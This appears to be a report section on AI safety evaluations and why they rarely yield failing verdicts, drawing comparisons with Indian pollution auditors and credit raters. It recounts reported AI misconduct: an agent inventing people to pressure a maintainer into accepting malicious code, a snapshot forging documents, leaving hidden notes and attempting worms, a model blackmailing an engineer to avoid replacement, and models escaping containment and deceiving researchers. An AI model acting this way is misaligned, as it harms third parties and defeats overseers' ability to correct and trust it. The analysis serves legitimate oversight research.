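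AISI faced a harder version of this problem on July 28, 2026. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and turning off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

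AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. A model that thinks the maintainer is part of an exercise may do things it would not do to a real person, so recognising a test could make its behaviour look worse. The result is much more worrying if the agent knew that the maintainer was real.

Reading a model's reasoning may not resolve this. The cheating study found that models often took forbidden actions without mentioning them, and they could also believe they were being tested without mentioning it. A count of how often models mention being tested is therefore likely to be too low.

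This incident did not produce a failing verdict either. AISI stressed that the public could not buy the models in the configurations it had tested, and that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The changes it announced were to its own procedures, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI also plans an independent review by METR, which lists AISI among its financial supporters.

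### What a clean result leaves open

Testers can also miss an ability by not trying hard enough to draw it out. AISI and CAISI reduce this risk by testing models without their usual safeguards, and AISI had allowed internet access for the same reason. AISI's new controls will make its tests safer but could make them less like a real attack, though it hopes to keep the realism they need.

Faulty tasks can also make a model look safer, because a model that fails an impossible task looks less capable than it is. AISI found faulty tasks in both its cheating study and the July incident, each time after the models' behaviour had set off a security alert. A model that had given up would have attracted less attention.

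Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in one of its 35 runs in the July incident. If its true rate was one in 35, the chance of seeing nothing in another 35 runs would be

$$\left(\frac{34}{35}\right)^{35}\approx 36\%.$$

With only ten runs, the chance of seeing nothing would be about 75%. As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour never appears in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. After 475 clean runs, that limit is about 0.6%, or some 6,000 cases in a million uses. The limit applies only to the conditions the testers tried, so it doesn't cover an attacker with better tools.

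Many safety tests also leave out how serious each failure was. A January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 79% of them reduce safety to binary pass or fail rates. If one model tells two offensive jokes in 100 tests and another gives two sets of instructions for making a pathogen, both score 98% on a binary benchmark. CAISI's figures of 94% and 8% are rates of this kind, so they do not measure how much harm the answers could have done.

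## Findings that delayed or restricted a model

Companies sometimes hold a model back because of what someone found in it. Anthropic did not release the version of Claude Opus 4 that an outside evaluator warned against in 2025, and it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in 2026. OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026 and called off a launch. In most of these cases, the company's own staff already believed the finding and could act on it within weeks.

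### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception in situations where they would help it reach a goal. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic quotes in its May 2025 system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading worms. It sometimes kept up a deception when questioned.

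Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often when deception was useful. Anthropic published this advice, which is a clear failing verdict.

However, the verdict applied to the snapshot, and Anthropic kept training the model. Its staff had already noticed much of the same behaviour. They attributed most of it to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Most of Apollo's tests included a system prompt telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

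While investigating, the staff found that they had accidentally left the only dataset containing harmful system prompts out of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. They restored it, but they did not think the omission was the only cause, so they also made several other changes to the training. In Anthropic's own tests, the changes clearly reduced compliance with harmful system prompts. When a system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

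Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, which led it to believe that the released version behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". Some of Anthropic's other results were hard to square with this conclusion. In one test, the final model learned that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values, and did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had deliberately designed the test so that the model's only other option was to accept the replacement. The final model also still tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed the escape had already begun, because staff had added training against this only very late.

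Apollo's tests would have been especially useful for a second check because Anthropic could hardly have trained the model to pass them. Apollo had not shared their full details with the company, as Anthropic mentions in a later pilot risk report. By contrast, Anthropic staff had used their own audit tool to write a few dozen training prompts for Opus 4. They were confident that so few prompts had not affected their later results, and they are probably right. But after repairing a model, a company generally learns less from a familiar test than from an unfamiliar one.

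Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that a repair has a 70% chance of working and that a repaired model passes any test 95% of the time. A model that is still faulty passes the company's familiar test 60% of the time, but an unfamiliar one only 20% of the time. If the model passes the familiar test, the chance that it is still faulty is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.60}{0.30\times0.60+0.70\times0.95}\approx 21\%.$$

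If it passes the unfamiliar test, the chance is about 8%.

It is hard to know how much difference Apollo's advice made. Anthropic had seen the problem for itself and would probably have fixed it anyway, and there is no public sign that the advice delayed the launch.

### A restriction that no rule required

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the general public. The model could find and exploit, without human help, unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave some organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only. It reasoned that defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws, but that attackers could use it just as well if anyone could buy access.

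Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict the model. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It wrote that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It assessed hacking skills in a separate part of the document.

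Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic generously interpreted its policy's threshold of "significant help" to serious attackers developing novel chemical or biological weapons. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. But it said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May.

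Anthropic explained away a threshold that its model had arguably crossed, then restricted the model for a danger that crossed no threshold. Both decisions were defensible, but they also fit Mowshowitz's doubt that written thresholds still bind leading developers. The drawback of relying on a company's judgement instead is that Anthropic could have lifted the restriction as freely as it imposed it.

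By June, Anthropic had released a more capable model than Mythos Preview, in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. The restriction on Mythos Preview had in effect given the company time to build a version it was willing to sell.

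### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's pre-release tests missed important problems in a model trained for long tasks. In July 2026, the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that new kinds of failure had appeared during limited use by staff. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

That month OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* points out that this happened during a scheduled safety test. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

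Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause on August 18. OpenAI cited both the break-in and its preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons, so an assessment contributed to the decision.

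OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but the order of events suggests that the incident mattered a great deal. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions straight after the break-in and did not determine that Astra might be Critical until August 7. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely.

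The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. When the pause ended, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to meet the new security standard, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold with no announced restart date.

OpenAI now required closer monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the job. Uncertainty was therefore a reason to pause, as it had been under Anthropic's old policy. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched, and OpenAI wrote that the wider security work had brought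 "great cost and delays to frontier research."

### The September pause and the rules that followed

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced these measures, one of its internal research models escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

The first news reports suggested a different cause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. But OpenAI made that disclosure on September 25, and it later said the pause had started on September 20. According to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026), OpenAI's incident report connects the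 pause to the escape, during which the mechanism for stopping the model also failed.

OpenAI had announced controls in August meant to keep a single compromised job from reaching the internet. Either those controls did not work or OpenAI had not yet applied them to this environment. The second is plausible, since the company had only started to put them in place in August. Either way, OpenAI had resumed some training before it could reliably contain its models.

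OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This left the decision to OpenAI. The company also expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged. On September 28 it added that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases.

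A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to give the order, for which the August procedure had allowed up to an hour. One of the new rules removes that delay for the most obvious kind of escape. A job now stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

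### A launch that OpenAI called off

During the September pause, OpenAI also decided not to go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest recent case of a company failing its own model before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

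*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. News outlets disagreed about whether the decision was final. Beaumont called it a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model.

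OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity, which its framework allows once safeguards are in place. But Jain objected to how Astra's successor behaved. Filters and access limits help little when a model ignores instructions, so OpenAI had more reason to withhold the successor.

OpenAI was also under less commercial pressure to release the model because it had just put GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models on sale. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while Sam Altman was calling for a slowdown. These circumstances made the decision easier, but they don't suggest that the researchers' concerns were false.

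### Who believed the finding and what acting cost

| Case | Source of the finding | When it came | Remedy | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 snapshot, 2025 | Apollo and Anthropic's staff | During training | More training | Extra training work |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Before general release | Limited access, then blocking safeguards | Sales to the public |
| First OpenAI pause | A break-in and evidence about Astra | During testing and training | Isolation and monitoring | Two weeks of some training, about 20% monitoring overhead |
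| Second OpenAI pause | An escape | During training | Stronger containment | 11 days of frontier training and testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Shortly before a planned launch | None announced at the time | An October launch |

Apollo was the only outside assessor in these cases, and Anthropic's staff had largely reached the same view of the snapshot on their own. None of these cases shows a company giving up a release because an outsider convinced it of a danger its own staff doubted.

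The evidence was also unusually concrete. People could read the record of a model forging a document, or watch it exploit a browser flaw. OpenAI didn't need a survey to establish that its models had attacked another company. In February, by contrast, Anthropic's staff had to estimate whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, a result that is much easier to dispute.

In every case, the company lost little by acting. The pauses lasted two weeks or less, and Anthropic had a version of its next model ready for general use about two months after it restricted Mythos Preview. None of these delays came close to the pause of several years that Karnofsky had feared. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run had no fixed end, so it could have set the company back much more than the other measures did. The other decisions provide little evidence of what a company would do if a finding required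 it to stop for a year.

Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after its models had already reached systems they were supposed to stay out of. Such incidents are hard to dismiss as faults in the test, which may be why they led to pauses when ambiguous test results usually do not. But an incident is a poor substitute for an assessment, because it may harm someone else before the developer discovers the problem.

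### Problems that companies fix before release

A defender of the companies could say that cases like the missing dataset show assessment working well. If developers find a fault during training and fix it, the released model passes and nobody counts a failure, as in the careful-developer half of the earlier 100-model example.

The objection is partly right. Anthropic caught a serious problem in Opus 4 while it could still retrain the model, and OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests. Companies probably fix many smaller faults that outsiders never hear about. This work must explain some of the shortage of failing verdicts, and that is easier to verify when a company publishes its early findings, as Anthropic did with Apollo's.

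But a repair only counts as a success if it works, and a second round of Apollo's tests would have given outsiders more evidence of whether Opus 4's repair had worked. The repair must also come before the fault does damage. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before an assessor who only checked models just before release would have started. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued after the attack that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He wrote that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

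Apollo's 2025 advice had covered internal use for similar reasons. In the first week that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4 for programming, an older Claude model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 records of Opus 4's work, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. Such a review can find harmful actions only after the model has taken them. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time ran a 24-hour check before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, but Anthropic later described several problematic actions by early internal versions, so a day of testing was evidently too short to reveal everything that mattered.

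Hobbhahn and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training. Axios found that outside testers were instead getting less time, sometimes days rather than weeks, and often had to share limited access to a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these limits exist because companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Earlier testing would require even more goodwill from the companies.

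Early testing would also make a negative finding easier to accept. Apollo reported on Opus 4 when Anthropic could still change how it trained the model, whereas the same advice a few days before launch would have forced Anthropic to either delay the launch or disregard it. But a company keeps changing its model after an early test, so an evaluator has to test again later to cover the released product as well.

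## What research on auditors and credit raters has found

METR took no payment for its reviews of Anthropic but needed the company's permission to see the evidence, and nobody can know what it would have written without that dependence. Testing whether such a relationship changes verdicts requires comparing assessors' work under different arrangements, as economists have done with pollution auditors in India. Studies of credit ratings are less conclusive, but they show how ratings can become inflated even when every rater is honest.

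### Pollution auditors hired by the polluters

The High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced outside pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported the results to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

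Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the system produced unreliable information.

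*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

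### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old system, 73% of the readings auditors reported were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When engineers repeated the measurements, only 19% were in that range. The engineers found 59% of readings over the limit, compared with only 7% in the auditors' reports.

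The repeat measurements showed that the plants' real emissions were widely spread, so the cluster of reported figures just below the limit didn't come from plants spending just enough on filters to comply. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring properly. Since a cluster alone doesn't prove cheating, outsiders would need similar repeat measurements to resolve the suspicion raised by xAI's three scores just under its limit on lying.

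| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra compliance reported by auditors, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row compares the share of readings that auditors reported as legal with the share that engineers found to be legal. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just inside the limit.

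Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

### What the plants did next

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

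The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator's penalties gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an accurate report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

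Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and if auditors were not randomly assigned, one who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

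Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015, the regulator introduced fixed fees and software that assigns auditors at random. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had still not introduced on-site rechecks four years later. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed. The experiment did not test this reduced version, so its results don't show how well the reform works without rechecks.

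### Why borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale from AAA down to D. Bonds rated BBB or better are called "investment grade" and those below are called "junk". Some pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, so a small difference in rating can matter a great deal to the company or government issuing the bond.

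Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that too many people were getting the information without paying, for example by photocopying it, so agencies began to charge issuers instead and published the ratings for everyone. The change also gave agencies access to issuers' confidential information. By 2011, issuers paid for 99% of outstanding ratings from agencies recognised by the US government.

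The agencies argued that concern for their reputations kept them honest, since a record of bad ratings would cost them more money than upsetting one client. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, concluded that issuers' influence did not cause significant conflicts of interest. By 2008, its staff had found that, at some agencies, people involved in rating decisions were also discussing fees, which violated the agencies' own policies.

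Investors did not necessarily want tougher credit ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades of bonds they already own.

### Inflated ratings before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave very high ratings to risky products based on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. According to Bush, ratings of mortgage-backed securities got worse between early 2005 and mid-2007. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) describes how these products collapsed along with the subprime market and a global crisis followed.

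Many people outside the agencies were also too optimistic about mortgages, so the agencies' mistakes do not prove that issuers' money influenced them. Two studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing raters who had different incentives. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices with different levels of risk. Staff who monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one that rated the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

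An analyst can also inflate a rating without meaning to. *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom* (Raghavan, 2019) argues that analysts make many defensible choices about data and statistical methods, and that an analyst who already believes a product is safe may keep choosing the options that confirm that belief. Raghavan borrows the idea from psychology, where researchers in one simulation who could freely make four common choices found a nonexistent effect in 61% of cases, although their statistical test was supposed to limit such errors to 5%. Raghavan doesn't claim to have shown that this caused the bad ratings, but argues that an investigator would struggle to tell unintentional inflation from deliberate inflation.

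### Whether competition helps

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the credit rating market, and many policymakers hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether it did by using the growth of Fitch, a third agency. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but grew much faster in some industries than others.

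Where Fitch gained more market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency accepts the cost of being strict today because it expects profitable business later, and new rivals reduce those future profits. Reputation is also a weak restraint when mistakes take years to emerge, and agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before final repayment is due.

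In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute these findings. They re-examined Fitch's growth, accounted differently for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. If they are right, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway.

Competition has had different effects in different markets. Becker and Milbourn cite studies in which a second rater of insurance companies made ratings more informative and competition made stock analysts better. Stock analysts get their money indirectly from investors rather than from the companies they study, and they make short-term predictions that people can soon check. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments, found that DBRS, a smaller agency, was relatively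 lenient as it tried to expand, and that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

### Choosing the best of several honest ratings

Issuers can get inflated ratings even if nobody at an agency is biased. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that can ask several agencies for private ratings of a financial product and publish only the most favourable. Each agency's errors average out to zero, but the published ratings are too high on average because issuers hide the low ones.

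Suppose two equally skilled raters make independent errors, $X$ and $Y$, that follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The higher error is their average plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(X,Y)=\frac{X+Y}{2}+\frac{|X-Y|}{2}.$$

The first term averages zero. The gap averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the published rating is too high by an average of

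$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

With three raters, the average error is $3\sigma/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about $0.85\,\sigma$.

The table applies this to two invented products, one simple and one complex. Both deserve 60 points out of 100 and need 70 to pass. Raters' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for the simple product and 20 for the complex one.

| Raters consulted | Average published score, simple | Average published score, complex | Chance of passing, simple | Chance of passing, complex |
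|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 64.2 | 76.9 | 7% | 67% |

Neither product deserves to pass, but the seller of the complex product can get a passing score about two-thirds of the time when there are three raters.

The effect is smaller if raters tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.75, the average inflation falls by half, to $0.28\,\sigma$. But correlated errors only reduce what a seller gains by shopping around. Raters who share a mistaken assumption will all make the same error, and a seller could publish every rating without revealing it.

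Skreta and Veldkamp note that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but inflated ratings became a major concern only in the 2000s. The growing complexity of the products being rated helps to explain the delay. Raters mostly agree about a simple bond, so its seller gains little by hiding a rating and may publish them all to reassure buyers. They disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages, so its seller has more to gain by hiding the lower ratings. Sales of structured-finance CDOs, one type of complex product, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. A seller who plans to shop for ratings may even prefer to make a product more complex.

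This explanation works only if buyers don't realise that ratings are missing. If they treated every missing rating as bad news, sellers would have to publish every rating, much as companies with good security had to disclose it in the earlier example. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that buyers were used to simple products and had not yet seen enough results from complex ones to notice the bias.

Ratings shopping probably mattered little for ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate almost all of those sold publicly in the United States, and they can use public accounts to do so even when an issuer refuses to pay. But the seller of a complex product can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information an agency would need.

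### Ratings that kept the right order

Defenders of the agencies could point out that ratings still helped investors identify riskier borrowers. In Partnoy's account of this side of the debate before the crisis, agencies had made some conspicuous mistakes, such as rating the energy company Enron investment grade shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001, but ratings overall were correlated with defaults. Becker and Milbourn's results also support the defence, since junk-rated companies were more than twice as likely to default as investment-grade ones even where competition between agencies was strongest.

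But investors and regulators also rely on the level of a rating. Suppose three bonds deserve ratings of A, BBB and BB, and an agency rates each one grade too high, at AA, A and BBB. They are still in the right order, but the weakest is now rated investment grade, so a cautious pension fund may buy it. Ratings also didn't always rank different kinds of product correctly. Research cited by Skreta and Veldkamp found that complex CDOs defaulted significantly more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings.

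Partnoy argues that many credit ratings were in demand because regulations required them, even if they contained little information. An agency whose approval is legally necessary can keep its customers despite a poor record, so it has less reason to protect its reputation.

After the crisis, the US Congress asked the SEC for a system that would stop issuers from choosing who first rated their complex products. The leading proposal would have assigned agencies much as Gujarat assigned auditors, but the SEC never adopted it. The European Union kept issuer-paid ratings but required issuers to rotate agencies and get two ratings in some cases. A new American oversight office found failures at the agencies, but Partnoy complains that it didn't name those responsible in its reports, so their reputations weren't damaged.

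### What carries over to AI

AI companies can usually choose their outside assessors and decide whether to invite them back, as Gujarat's plants could under the old system. The experiment makes it more plausible that this power affects verdicts, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for an unpaid evaluator such as METR, whose staff may care more about AI safety than the auditors cared about pollution.

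Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. A pooled fund could remove an evaluator's financial dependence on a company, but the company could still refuse access to a model. In Gujarat, roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a given year, even though the law required them to and the regulator could close plants that didn't. Random assignment would do little if an AI company could turn away its assigned evaluator.

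Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, and all of them made standard measurements. An AI evaluator may need weeks to understand a company's training methods and internal monitoring, and few organisations can do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields might need assignments of more than a year. That would give them time to learn, but also time to grow close to the company.

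Rating shopping is a danger in AI assessment because assessors often disagree and companies can keep reviews private. A company could commission three honest reviews and publish only the most reassuring one. It may even be able to hide that it took part in a review, as companies could in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot. Shopping is harder when assessors don't need the company's help, as with ordinary corporate bonds or an AI model that anyone can download.

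Shopping for a favorable result could be a worse problem for tests of dangerous capabilities than in the example above, where raters were as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. Capability tests are more likely to understate than overstate what a model can do, so the average result may already be too reassuring before a company picks the most favorable one.

An AI company may not need a lenient tester to pass its model. The limit in Gujarat was precise, so auditors had to report a false number to make a dirty plant look legal. Loosely worded AI thresholds leave assessors as much room for interpretation as Raghavan's analysts had. A company can therefore report its results accurately and still pass its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

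### Few outcomes to check against

The biggest difference is that mistakes in AI safety assessments are harder to discover. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again within days, and investors can eventually compare thousands of credit ratings with actual defaults. Nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk in the same way, because no catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks are meant to prevent has happened.

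Suppose one assessor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. We initially consider each equally likely to be right, and then ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability that the more optimistic assessor is right rises only to

$$\frac{0.999^{10}}{0.999^{10}+0.99^{10}}\approx 52\%.$$

If two assessors put the yearly default risk of 1,000 similar bonds at 0.1% and 1%, one would expect about one default in the first year and the other about ten. The number of defaults would usually show who was closer. With AI, even a tenfold error could go undetected for a decade, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent the harm.

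Some parts of an AI assessment can be rechecked, much as pollution readings can. An independent team could rerun a random fifth of a company's tests on the same version of a model and publish any differences. It could also repeat attacks on the model's safeguards, or check whether filters were running on all the traffic they were meant to cover. These checks would catch false or careless reporting, but they could not confirm a judgement that the overall risk is "very low".

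Rechecks could also repeat an error in the test itself. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, which is one reason to make rechecks unannounced. But an AI model may detect that even an unannounced recheck is a test, and a second team may then get the same reassuring score as the first.

Assessors could get more feedback by predicting events common enough to tally, such as how often a model will take unauthorised actions, or whether it will reach a given score within six months. A good record would be a reason to trust an assessor's judgement about current models, but weaker evidence of their judgement about catastrophes, which may depend on abilities or behaviour that no earlier model has shown.

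## Laws and proposals to make a negative finding count

Gujarat was able to reform its pollution audits because the law already required plants to have them. AI developers now have legal duties too, in California, New York and the European Union. But these rules build on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, so each company still sets much of the standard an enforcer would judge it by.

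### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the country's first law regulating frontier model developers. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets its thresholds, judges its safeguards and uses outside assessors. However, the company picks the thresholds, and the law doesn't require an audit. When a company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part.

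SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That exception would protect many inflated verdicts. An engineer who sincerely interprets an ambiguous test result as reassuring is acting in good faith, so the state would have to show that the interpretation was unreasonable.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code goes further than either American law on outside assessment. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one.

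| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Company discloses any | No audit required | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
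| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

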